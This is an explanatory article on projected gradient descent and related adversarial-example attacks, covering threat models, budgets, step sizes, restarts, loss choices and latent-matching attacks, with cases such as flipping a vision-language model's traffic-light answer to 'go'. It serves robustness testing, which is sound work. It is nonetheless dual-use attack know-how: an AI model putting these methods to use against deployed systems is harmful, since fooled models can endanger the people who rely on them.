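# Projected gradient descent attacks on neural networks: what they require of the network and how their strength is measured

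## Adversarial examples and the terms of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that a model's output becomes wrong or becomes what the attacker chose. In the textbook case, every pixel in a photograph shifts by a few shades. The picture looks the same to a person, but a neural network that had labelled it correctly now gives it another label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding such an alteration when the attacker has the network's weights. Researchers mostly use it to test the robustness of their own and each other's models.

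The method works on current systems with little change. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies it to PaliGemma 2, an open model that takes a picture and a question and produces text. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, the model output "stop". Fewer than ten steps of PGD on the pixels changed the output to "go".

### The gradient with respect to the input

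A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible label. It computes this output through a long chain of simple operations, whose constants are the weights θ.

A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from a desired result. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. An entry of 3 means that raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the attacker needs no additional algorithm to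 obtain ∇ₓL.

The attacker can also use a loss other than the training loss. NVIDIA built a loss from two logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to possible next words, by subtracting the score for "go" from the score for "stop". Lowering this loss raises the score for "go" relative to "stop". After four steps "stop" still scored higher, at 13.1 to 11.8, but after eight steps "go" scored higher, at 13.3 to 9.1.

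### Encoder and latent

Many networks do not produce a label. Their first part, the encoder, maps an observation to an internal vector, the latent, and the rest of the network works from that vector. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one such network, a world model, which predicts future states from observations and actions so that an agent can plan. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues attacked this model in *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026). The model's encoder turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values, into 192 numbers.

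The planner compares only latents. It encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the latent that each candidate action sequence would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted latent has the smallest squared Euclidean distance to the goal's latent. An attack on such a system does not need labels. The attacker chooses a false latent, uses the distance between it and the encoder's output as the loss, and searches for a small change to the image that brings the output to the false latent.

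### Early history

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names a forerunner from 1988, by Kearns and Li. For some years, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, got only 0.025% of the files past it, and wrongly credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

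*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the work dates from 2013, and 2017 is the year of the online copy), which Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote, supplied a better attack. It followed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input and pulled the sample back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original. On handwritten digits, the attack turned a "3" into a "7" for a linear classifier, with the total change across 784 pixels capped at 5,000 grey levels. On PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but hardly remove it, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. Neural networks looked much sturdier because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the descent stalled after a few steps. An extra term that drew the search towards typical harmless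 files got many more samples through.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks learn, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would produce a chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label randomly picked photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two grey levels out of 255. Networks trained separately, with other settings or on other data, also misclassified many of these examples.

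A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They used this explanation to derive a one-step attack.

The two 2013 papers posed different problems. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that flips the label, while Biggio's group limited the size of the change and looked for the greatest effect within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that security tests need the second version, since a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary. PGD addresses the second version, so every PGD result comes with a limit on the size of the change.

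### The threat model

A threat model specifies in advance what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as an integral part of any defence, because a claim of robustness without one tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, a claim that sets no limit on changes to an image is trivial to refute, because an attacker who can repaint the whole image can always change the predicted label.

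The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and gradients, and black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and read outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box cases between them, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which PGD does not need. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers grant it because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, it allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measure of a defence.

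An untargeted attack seeks any wrong result, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both in terms of a classifier C, the true label y and the altered input x_adv. An untargeted attack needs C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted attack needs C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is a label fixed beforehand. The security literature can use these terms differently. Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" if it is aimed at particular samples or users, and "error-specific" if it seeks a chosen wrong label.

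Bhosikar and colleagues state all the terms of their attack on the world model. The attacker has the encoder's public weights and can render a false target scene. The attacker may alter the goal image, the live camera frame or both, within a per-pixel limit, but may not change the weights, the predictor, the planner, the planner's random numbers or the success criterion. The attacker aims to make the encoder represent an object at a location the attacker chooses.

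### Norms, budgets and 8/255

The perturbation δ is the change added to the clean input x, and the budget ε is the largest size of δ that the threat model allows. A norm measures this size. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value change by at most 8 levels. A value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208, while a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11 because the result must be a valid image.

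An ε can't be interpreted without its norm, because L2 and L∞ budgets are on different scales. Changing each of the d input values by ε produces a change of L2 length ε√d, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this to convert one budget into the other. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 could also turn 49 pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone, which would exceed an L∞ budget of 8/255.

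An ε value is ambiguous unless its scale is stated. On the 0-to-1 scale, one grey level is 0.0039. Goodfellow and colleagues write ε = 0.007 for a change of one grey level because GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked, first converts pixels to another range. Applying ε = 8/255 after such a conversion is therefore a different test from applying it to the raw image.

### Why small changes add up

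A score that is a weighted sum of three inputs illustrates the linear explanation. The weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), and the sign of the score determines the label. The clean inputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) give a score of 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε where the weight is positive and adding ε where it is negative, so the perturbation is δ = −ε·sign(w).

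| Weight | Clean input | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Attacked, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | **0.9** | **0.55** | **−0.15** |

The change to each input lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight, so the score falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε in total. The label stays the same at ε = 0.1 and flips once ε exceeds 0.9/3.5, or about 0.26. Under an L2 budget, the best change is in the direction opposite to w and lowers the score by 2.29ε, where 2.29 is the Euclidean length of w.

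When the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, its input gradient is the weight vector w. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the general rule for any differentiable loss. To a first approximation, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by up to ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient, and one within an L2 budget of ε by up to ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

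The sum of absolute weights has one non-negative term per input. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score can move by εmn, which grows in proportion to n while no single input moves by more than ε. (A random change of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel.) Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the growth is slower because m itself depends on n. Engineers start a network with smaller weights where a neuron has more inputs, about 1/√n in size, to keep its output in a steady range, so the score can move by about ε√n. At ε = 8/255, that is about 0.9 for a small digit image with 784 pixels and 12 for a 224 × 224 colour image, although the score's normal range is the same for both. Their proof covers networks before training, but in their experiments the dependence on n persisted after training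 and weakened only under strong regularisation, a penalty on large gradients.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues carried the three-weight recipe over to deep networks by putting the input gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction of its sign:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign is positive here because the attacker is raising the loss for the correct label. It is negative for a targeted attack whose loss measures the distance from the chosen result.

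For a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM is the optimal L∞ attack, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This allows a large change, a quarter of the pixel range, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. At the same ε, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The most famous example is a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a step of 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to figures repeated by the vision-software company Ultralytics.

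Researchers disagree about whether linearity explains all this. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper argues that this refutes the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the first-order rule closely predicted the measured damage. Both findings can be true, because a path may cross many boundaries while the gradient changes little at each, so the number of regions does not determine how far the gradient has turned by the end of the path.

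One step is optimal against a weighted sum because its gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient can change direction as the input moves, so the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide further out. PGD, the attack used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore recomputes the gradient after every small step.

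## Running projected gradient descent step by step

PGD searches for the perturbation δ that raises a chosen loss the most while staying within the budget and leaving a valid image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes the problem as

maximise L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where the last condition applies to every pixel value. The loss of a deep network is too irregular for an exact solution, so PGD climbs it in small steps.

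### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a loss, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. An attack that raises the loss then runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random one within the budget.
2. Run the network on x + δ and backpropagate to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at that point.
3. Take a step of size α. Under an L∞ budget, add α·sign(g) to δ. Under an L2 budget, add α·g/‖g‖₂.
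4. Project. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.
5. Clip every value of x + δ to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.
6. Compute the loss and the output at the new point, and store the point if it is the best so far.
7. Go back to step 2 until the attack succeeds or T steps have passed.
8. Repeat the whole run from other random starts if time allows, and return the best point from all runs.

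An attacker who wants to lower a loss, such as the distance between an encoder's output and a false latent, subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Many implementations omit the check in steps 6 and 7. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) run all T steps without testing whether an earlier one has fooled the network. On an undefended classifier of ImageNet photographs, the median image needed only three steps to fool the network. The check saves time and can change the result, because the network may classify the image correctly again after a later step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, counted a success at any step when they attacked a defence made of several networks. They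 also ran a separate attack towards each wrong label and repeated it from five random starts. Together these measures lowered the defence's accuracy from just under 20% to under 5%, compared with the 57% its designers had reported.

### Why the sign, and why the normalised gradient

A small change v alters the loss by about g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, with one term per input value. Tramèr and colleagues define the steepest direction under a norm as the v of norm at most 1 that makes this sum largest.

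Under the L∞ norm, each vᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1 regardless of the others, so the steepest direction is sign(g), as in the three-weight example. Under the L2 norm, the squares of the entries can sum to at most 1. The sum Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ equals ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and v. It is largest when v has length 1 and points along g, so the steepest direction is g/‖g‖₂.

For g = (3, 0.01), the L∞ rule moves both values equally far, while the L2 rule moves the first value 300 times as far as the second. Under both rules, the length of the step does not depend on the gradient's overall size, so even tiny gradients produce full-length steps. However, a value does not move if its gradient entry is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero.

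Under L∞, the attacker projects the perturbation δ by clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Under L2, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its L2 length exceeds ε. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.3, −0.05, 0.02) becomes (0.1, −0.05, 0.02) under L∞ and about (0.098, −0.016, 0.007) under L2.

For L∞, steps 4 and 5 can be combined by clipping each pixel value to between max(0, x − ε) and min(1, x + ε). For L2, clipping after the projection never lengthens the perturbation, so the result stays within both limits, though it may not be the nearest such point to the one before projection.

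### A worked example with two variables

This example uses the loss L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, with a and b limited to [−1, 1]. The clean input is (0, 0), where the loss is 0, and the perturbation limit ε is 1. The gradient is (1 − 3b, 0.5 − 3a), so the slope in each variable depends on the value of the other.

At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0.5). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The loss there is 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, which is lower than at the start. The drop comes from the term −3ab, which doesn't affect the gradient at the origin but contributes −3 to the loss at (1, 1).

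PGD with a step of 0.25 starts in the same direction and then turns:

| Step | (a, b) | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.19 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.19 | (1.75, −1.75) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 2.25 | (2.5, −2.5) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.88 | (3.25, −2.5) |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 3.5 | (4, −2.5) |

After one step the slope in b is negative, so b decreases from then on. At step 5 the projection holds a at 1 while b keeps decreasing. At (1, −1) the gradient points out of the square in both variables, so the attack stays at this point, which has the maximum loss in the square.

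A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at a different corner. The gradient there is (−0.5, 2), so the first step goes to (−0.75, 0.75), and the next reaches (−1, 1), where the loss is 2.5. The gradient at that corner is (−2, 3.5), so the attack stays there too, although another corner has a higher loss. With very small steps, the line b = a + 1/6 separates the starting points that lead to each corner, and 42% of uniformly random starts lie on the side that leads to (−1, 1). Five independent random starts would all miss the best corner only about 1.3% of the time.

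The step size also matters. From (0, 0), a step of 0.5 leads to (0.5, 0.5), where both slopes are negative, so the next step returns to (0, 0). The attack alternates between these two points forever, and its loss never rises above 0. Steps of 1 and 2 end in similar loops.

### Step size and number of steps

An input value can move at most αT in T steps of size α. Ten steps of ε/10 therefore reach the edge of the budget only for pixels whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout. One step in the wrong direction leaves a pixel 0.2ε short. In the example, four steps of 0.25 end at (1, −0.5) with a loss of 2.25 instead of 3.5. A random start requires a larger αT, because a pixel that begins at one edge must travel 2ε to reach the other.

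Tramèr and colleagues found that the choice of step size and number of steps had led to an overstated result for one defence, which trained several networks to differ from one another. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, meaning that 48.4% of test images were still labelled correctly under attack. Their attack used ten steps of ε/10. Tripling the step size cut robust accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference.

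A step that is too small can make PGD look weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this result for cybersecurity classifiers, using ten steps of 0.01. Those steps add up to 0.10, so with a budget of 0.30, PGD could move at most a third as far as FGSM moves in one step. The paper attributes PGD's weakness to clipping at small budgets, but clipping cannot be the cause, because it puts an overshooting point on the edge of the allowed region, where FGSM also puts it.

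*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes the same waste of budget and gives a step-size rule for L2 attacks. If successive steps behave like a random walk, T steps of length α cover a distance of about α√T, so α should be at least ε/√T, or ε/10 for 100 steps.

With large steps, the attack overshoots a maximum and comes back, because a sign step does not get shorter near it. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack the first time it returns to an earlier point. Plain PGD with a fixed step is deterministic, so from then on it repeats the same loop, and if it has not yet succeeded, it never will. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as a full run of 1,000 steps. It saved about 90% of the steps on four of five defended ImageNet models, but under 2% on two CIFAR-100 models. The rule does not apply to attacks with momentum or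 to networks with random components, where a return to the same point need not start a loop.

Step sizes between these extremes have generally done best in experiments. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares six sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps, and reports that ε/10 was best on average for L∞ and ε/4 for L2. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models under L∞, and found that ε/4 with momentum was most often the best. A sensible first setting is therefore ε/4 or ε/10 with at least 100 steps. The tester should then vary both the step size and the number of steps to see whether the result changes.

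*WITCHCRAFT* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) broke up the loops by drawing a random step size for every pixel at every step, with the same average as the fixed step size. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of random size left a robust accuracy of 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 steps of fixed size. At 100 steps, the advantage was only 0.09 percentage points.

### Restarts and the "universal" adversary

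PGD became the standard attack through its use in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label, δ stays within the budget and the average runs over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images, which researchers call adversarial training. It works only if the attack comes close to the true maximum. When the group trained networks on FGSM images with a large budget, the networks learned to resist FGSM and had no robustness to PGD.

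In the inner problem, a network's loss seems to have many separate maxima of nearly the same height. This makes the starting point much less important than in the two-variable example, where the two maxima were 3.5 and 2.5. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to each other.

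This led the group to call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where first-order means that an attack uses gradients but no higher derivatives. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. The conjecture is based on experiments and has no proof. Isolated maxima with far higher losses may still exist, but under the conjecture, gradient methods would struggle to find them. The conjecture also assumes that PGD runs until the loss levels off, which takes more than ten short steps, and that a higher loss means a more successful attack, which is not always true of cross-entropy.

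Restarts still help the attack, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the network's prediction for an image near the decision boundary. A tester who uses restarts counts an image as fooled if any run fooled it. On the group's defended MNIST network, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01, robust accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With 20 restarts, those figures fell to 90.4% and 89.3%.

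Chiang and colleagues compared adding steps with adding runs on the group's CIFAR-10 network. A single run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 45.29%, and ten runs of 20 steps reduced it to 45.21% with twice the computation. Adding steps was more efficient on that network, at least until the loss levelled off.

Repeating the same attack can also stop lowering accuracy when a different attack would still lower it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the ensemble defence's accuracy to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three repeats of PGD. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the clean one. After a few repeats, this attack fooled the network on every remaining image.

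Random starts make PGD slightly less effective when it runs for only a few steps. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the designers of this defence had got better results from a PGD variant that starts at the clean image. They took this as a sign that the attacks had not converged, since a random start normally helps.

### Cross-entropy and margin losses

Most attacks on classifiers increase the cross-entropy, which is also the usual training loss. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy needs no tuning and works well on many networks.

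It can fail when the network is very confident. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z stands for the logits and the sum runs over the wrong labels. If p_y is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0 and every term almost vanishes. The computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Tramèr and colleagues met a defence whose largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200. Its wrong labels had probabilities of around 10⁻⁸⁷, far too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent.

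Dividing all the logits by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged and can restore a gradient that has vanished. Croce and Hein showed this on one CIFAR-10 model, where PGD had been ineffective because almost every gradient entry was zero. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, and they needed a loss on the network's internal features to get it below 0.5%.

Cross-entropy also ignores how the remaining probability divides among the wrong labels. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give two altered versions of the same image:

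| | Correct label | Most likely wrong label | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Attack fails |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Attack succeeds |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects version 1, because the correct label has the lower probability there. But the remaining probability is spread over nine wrong labels, and none of them is more probable than the correct one. Liu and colleagues found 190 test images on which PGD failed to fool an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network but a margin-based attack succeeded. On those images, PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than the margin-based attack.

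A margin loss avoids this problem. It subtracts the logit of the correct label from the largest wrong logit, so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. NVIDIA's "go" minus "stop" score is a targeted version. The size of the margin still depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling can cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The result, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), stays the same if someone multiplies all the logits by a constant or adds a constant to them.

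On the 43 models tested, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the plain margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The two margin losses did about equally well on average, but on individual models the plain margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better.

No loss works best on every image. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy and the margin-based attack both fooled the network on 54.71% of test images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, and the margin-based attack alone on another 1.57%, so running both fools the network on more images than running either one. Their own attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct label and then, in further stages, raises the probability of the strongest wrong label above it. With 500 steps, SDM fooled the same network on 58.79% of images,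 against 56.55% for PGD. Against another defence, SDM beat PGD by six percentage points, but the margin-based attack also beat PGD by five.

### Auto-PGD and adaptive steps

Auto-PGD, also from Croce and Hein, sets the step size automatically. It starts with a large step of 2ε to explore the region and halves the step when progress stalls. It also uses momentum, adding 0.75 times the ordinary projected step and 0.25 times the previous move to the current point, then projecting the result again.

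The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, it continues from the best point found so far. In the two-variable example, this rule without the momentum term would loop at step sizes of 2, 1 and 0.5, return to (0, 0) each time, and reach the best corner once the step size fell to 0.25.

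Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. With cross-entropy, the models' average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00%, less than one point lower than under the best fixed-step version. Changing the loss had made a difference of more than four points, so it makes sense to consider the loss before the step rule.

Doldo and colleagues dispute even Auto-PGD's lead over fixed-step PGD. They tested seven defended CIFAR models, and fixed-step PGD reduced robust accuracy more than Auto-PGD on five of them, by 7 to 11 points more on four of those five. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, where Auto-PGD missed fewer than 0.03% of test images on which fixed-step PGD had succeeded. The gaps seem more likely to come from a difference in set-up than from a real weakness in Auto-PGD. In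 either case, fixed-step PGD is fast enough to run first, which leaves fewer images for the slower Auto-PGD.

Other recent work adjusts the step separately for each pixel. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from the identity sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ/|gᵢ|, which shows that a sign step is a gradient step with a separate multiplier, 1/|gᵢ|, for each input value. The multiplier depends only on the current gradient and grows without limit as that gradient approaches zero, so the steps do not converge. Their method, AdaMI, uses momentum for the direction and replaces |gᵢ| with a running average over past steps. These averages form the diagonal of the "adaptive matrix" in the title.

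They proved that AdaMI converges to the maximum if the loss is concave, meaning it has a single peak. The loss of a network is generally not concave, and neither is the loss in the two-variable example. In their experiments on an undefended ImageNet network, with ten steps of ε/10 at ε = 8/255, AdaMI fooled the network on 100% of images and PGD on 98.7%. A version that started from the clean image reached 99.6%, which fits the point about random starts and short steps. Because all these results are close to 100%, the white-box test gives little evidence about which method is stronger.

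The differences were larger when the group tested the same images on networks they had not attacked. Against one of these, Inception-v3, PGD's images succeeded 20.5% of the time and AdaMI's 38.4%. An older momentum attack with plain sign steps reached 36.8%, so most of the gain came from momentum.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Power of Decaying Steps* and allowed each pixel's multiplier only to shrink. They were responding to a finding that more steps can make an attack less successful. When they ran an attack with sign steps of constant size on one network, its success rate against a second network fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. This result applies to black-box attacks through a substitute network. A white-box tester who keeps the best iterate can't lose successes by running longer.

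### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a sequence of points, and testers sometimes inspect the whole sequence as well as the final result. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested how much inspecting the whole sequence adds, using three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained normally and the other two were trained adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack used 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random restarts.

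| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. For the two adversarially trained networks, the average loss rose along almost the same curve and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, since the two networks' robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. But the recorded runs used ε = 0.1, where the networks have nearly the same robust accuracy. The comparison does not support the conclusion, because one would expect similar curves at that budget.

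Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. Early in the attack it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks were almost equally robust at this budget, so a tester can't infer robustness from a steady gradient. The step at which each image first failed did separate the networks clearly, but this measure is robust accuracy counted step by step, so it was almost bound to match the final figure.

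The loss curve is still useful for checking the attack itself. In Durgule's runs it flattened before step 20, which suggests that more steps of the same kind would have raised the loss very little. A curve that is still rising at the last step means the attack stopped too early.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

PGD produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores them only as whole numbers. If the threat model assumes the attacker supplies an image file, the tester should round the altered image, run the network on the rounded version and report that result. If the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network, rounding is unnecessary.

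Rounding usually weakens an L∞ attack at 8/255 only slightly. Pixels at the edge of the budget have moved by exactly 8 levels, so rounding leaves them unchanged, and other pixels shift by at most half a level. If the attack starts from the clean image and takes steps of 2/255, every step already lands on whole levels. Some papers write the budget as 0.031, which is 7.9 levels. Rounding up to 8 would then exceed the budget, so the tester has to round towards the clean image.

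Rounding can weaken L2 attacks far more. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about a third of a grey level, so rounding to the nearest level would erase the perturbation.

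## Choosing what to attack inside the network

Most of the attacks described so far define their loss on labels or logits. PGD works the same way when the loss is defined on a latent, as in the attack on LeWorldModel's encoder.

### From the latent back to the pixels

Let f be the encoder, z = f(x + δ) its latent and ℓ(z) a loss on that latent. The Jacobian J has one row per latent value and one column per input value. Each entry gives the rate at which one latent value changes as one input value increases. The chain rule gives the input gradient as

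∇_δ ℓ = Jᵀ ∇_z ℓ,

the transposed Jacobian times the gradient at the latent.

The earlier three-input example becomes a small encoder if it gets a second output. The first latent value is the old score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and the second is x₂ + x₃. The clean inputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) give the latent (0.9, 0.7). Suppose the attacker wants the latent (0.4, 1.7) and uses the squared Euclidean distance to it, which starts at 1.25. The gradient at the latent is twice the difference, (1, −2), and the transposed Jacobian turns it into one entry per input:

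- input 1: 2 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 2
- input 2: −1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −3
- input 3: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.5

A sign step of 0.1 against this gradient changes the inputs to (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). The latent moves to (0.65, 0.9), and the loss falls to 0.70.

For LeWorldModel's encoder, J has 192 × 150,528 entries, or about 29 million, and it changes at every step. Backpropagation computes the gradient without building J. It starts from ∇_z ℓ and multiplies by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn until it reaches the pixels, which takes one forward and one backward pass. The tester computes the clean or target latent once in advance and treats it as a constant. The method requires every operation between the pixels and the latent to pass a gradient.

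### Matching the latent of another input

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the attack that pulls one image's latent towards another's. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, chose a layer of an image classifier, and searched for an image that minimised

‖f(x + δ) − f(x_guide)‖²

while no pixel value moved by more than 10 levels out of 255. They used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients and keeps each variable within fixed limits. PGD can solve the same problem.

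Although the loss contained no labels, the classifier CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never the source's. The attack targeted a late layer with 4,096 values, where a limit of 5 levels left on average 32% of the original distance between source and guide, 10 levels left 12%, and 25 levels left 5%. An early convolutional layer was much harder to match, with 66% of the distance left at 10 levels.

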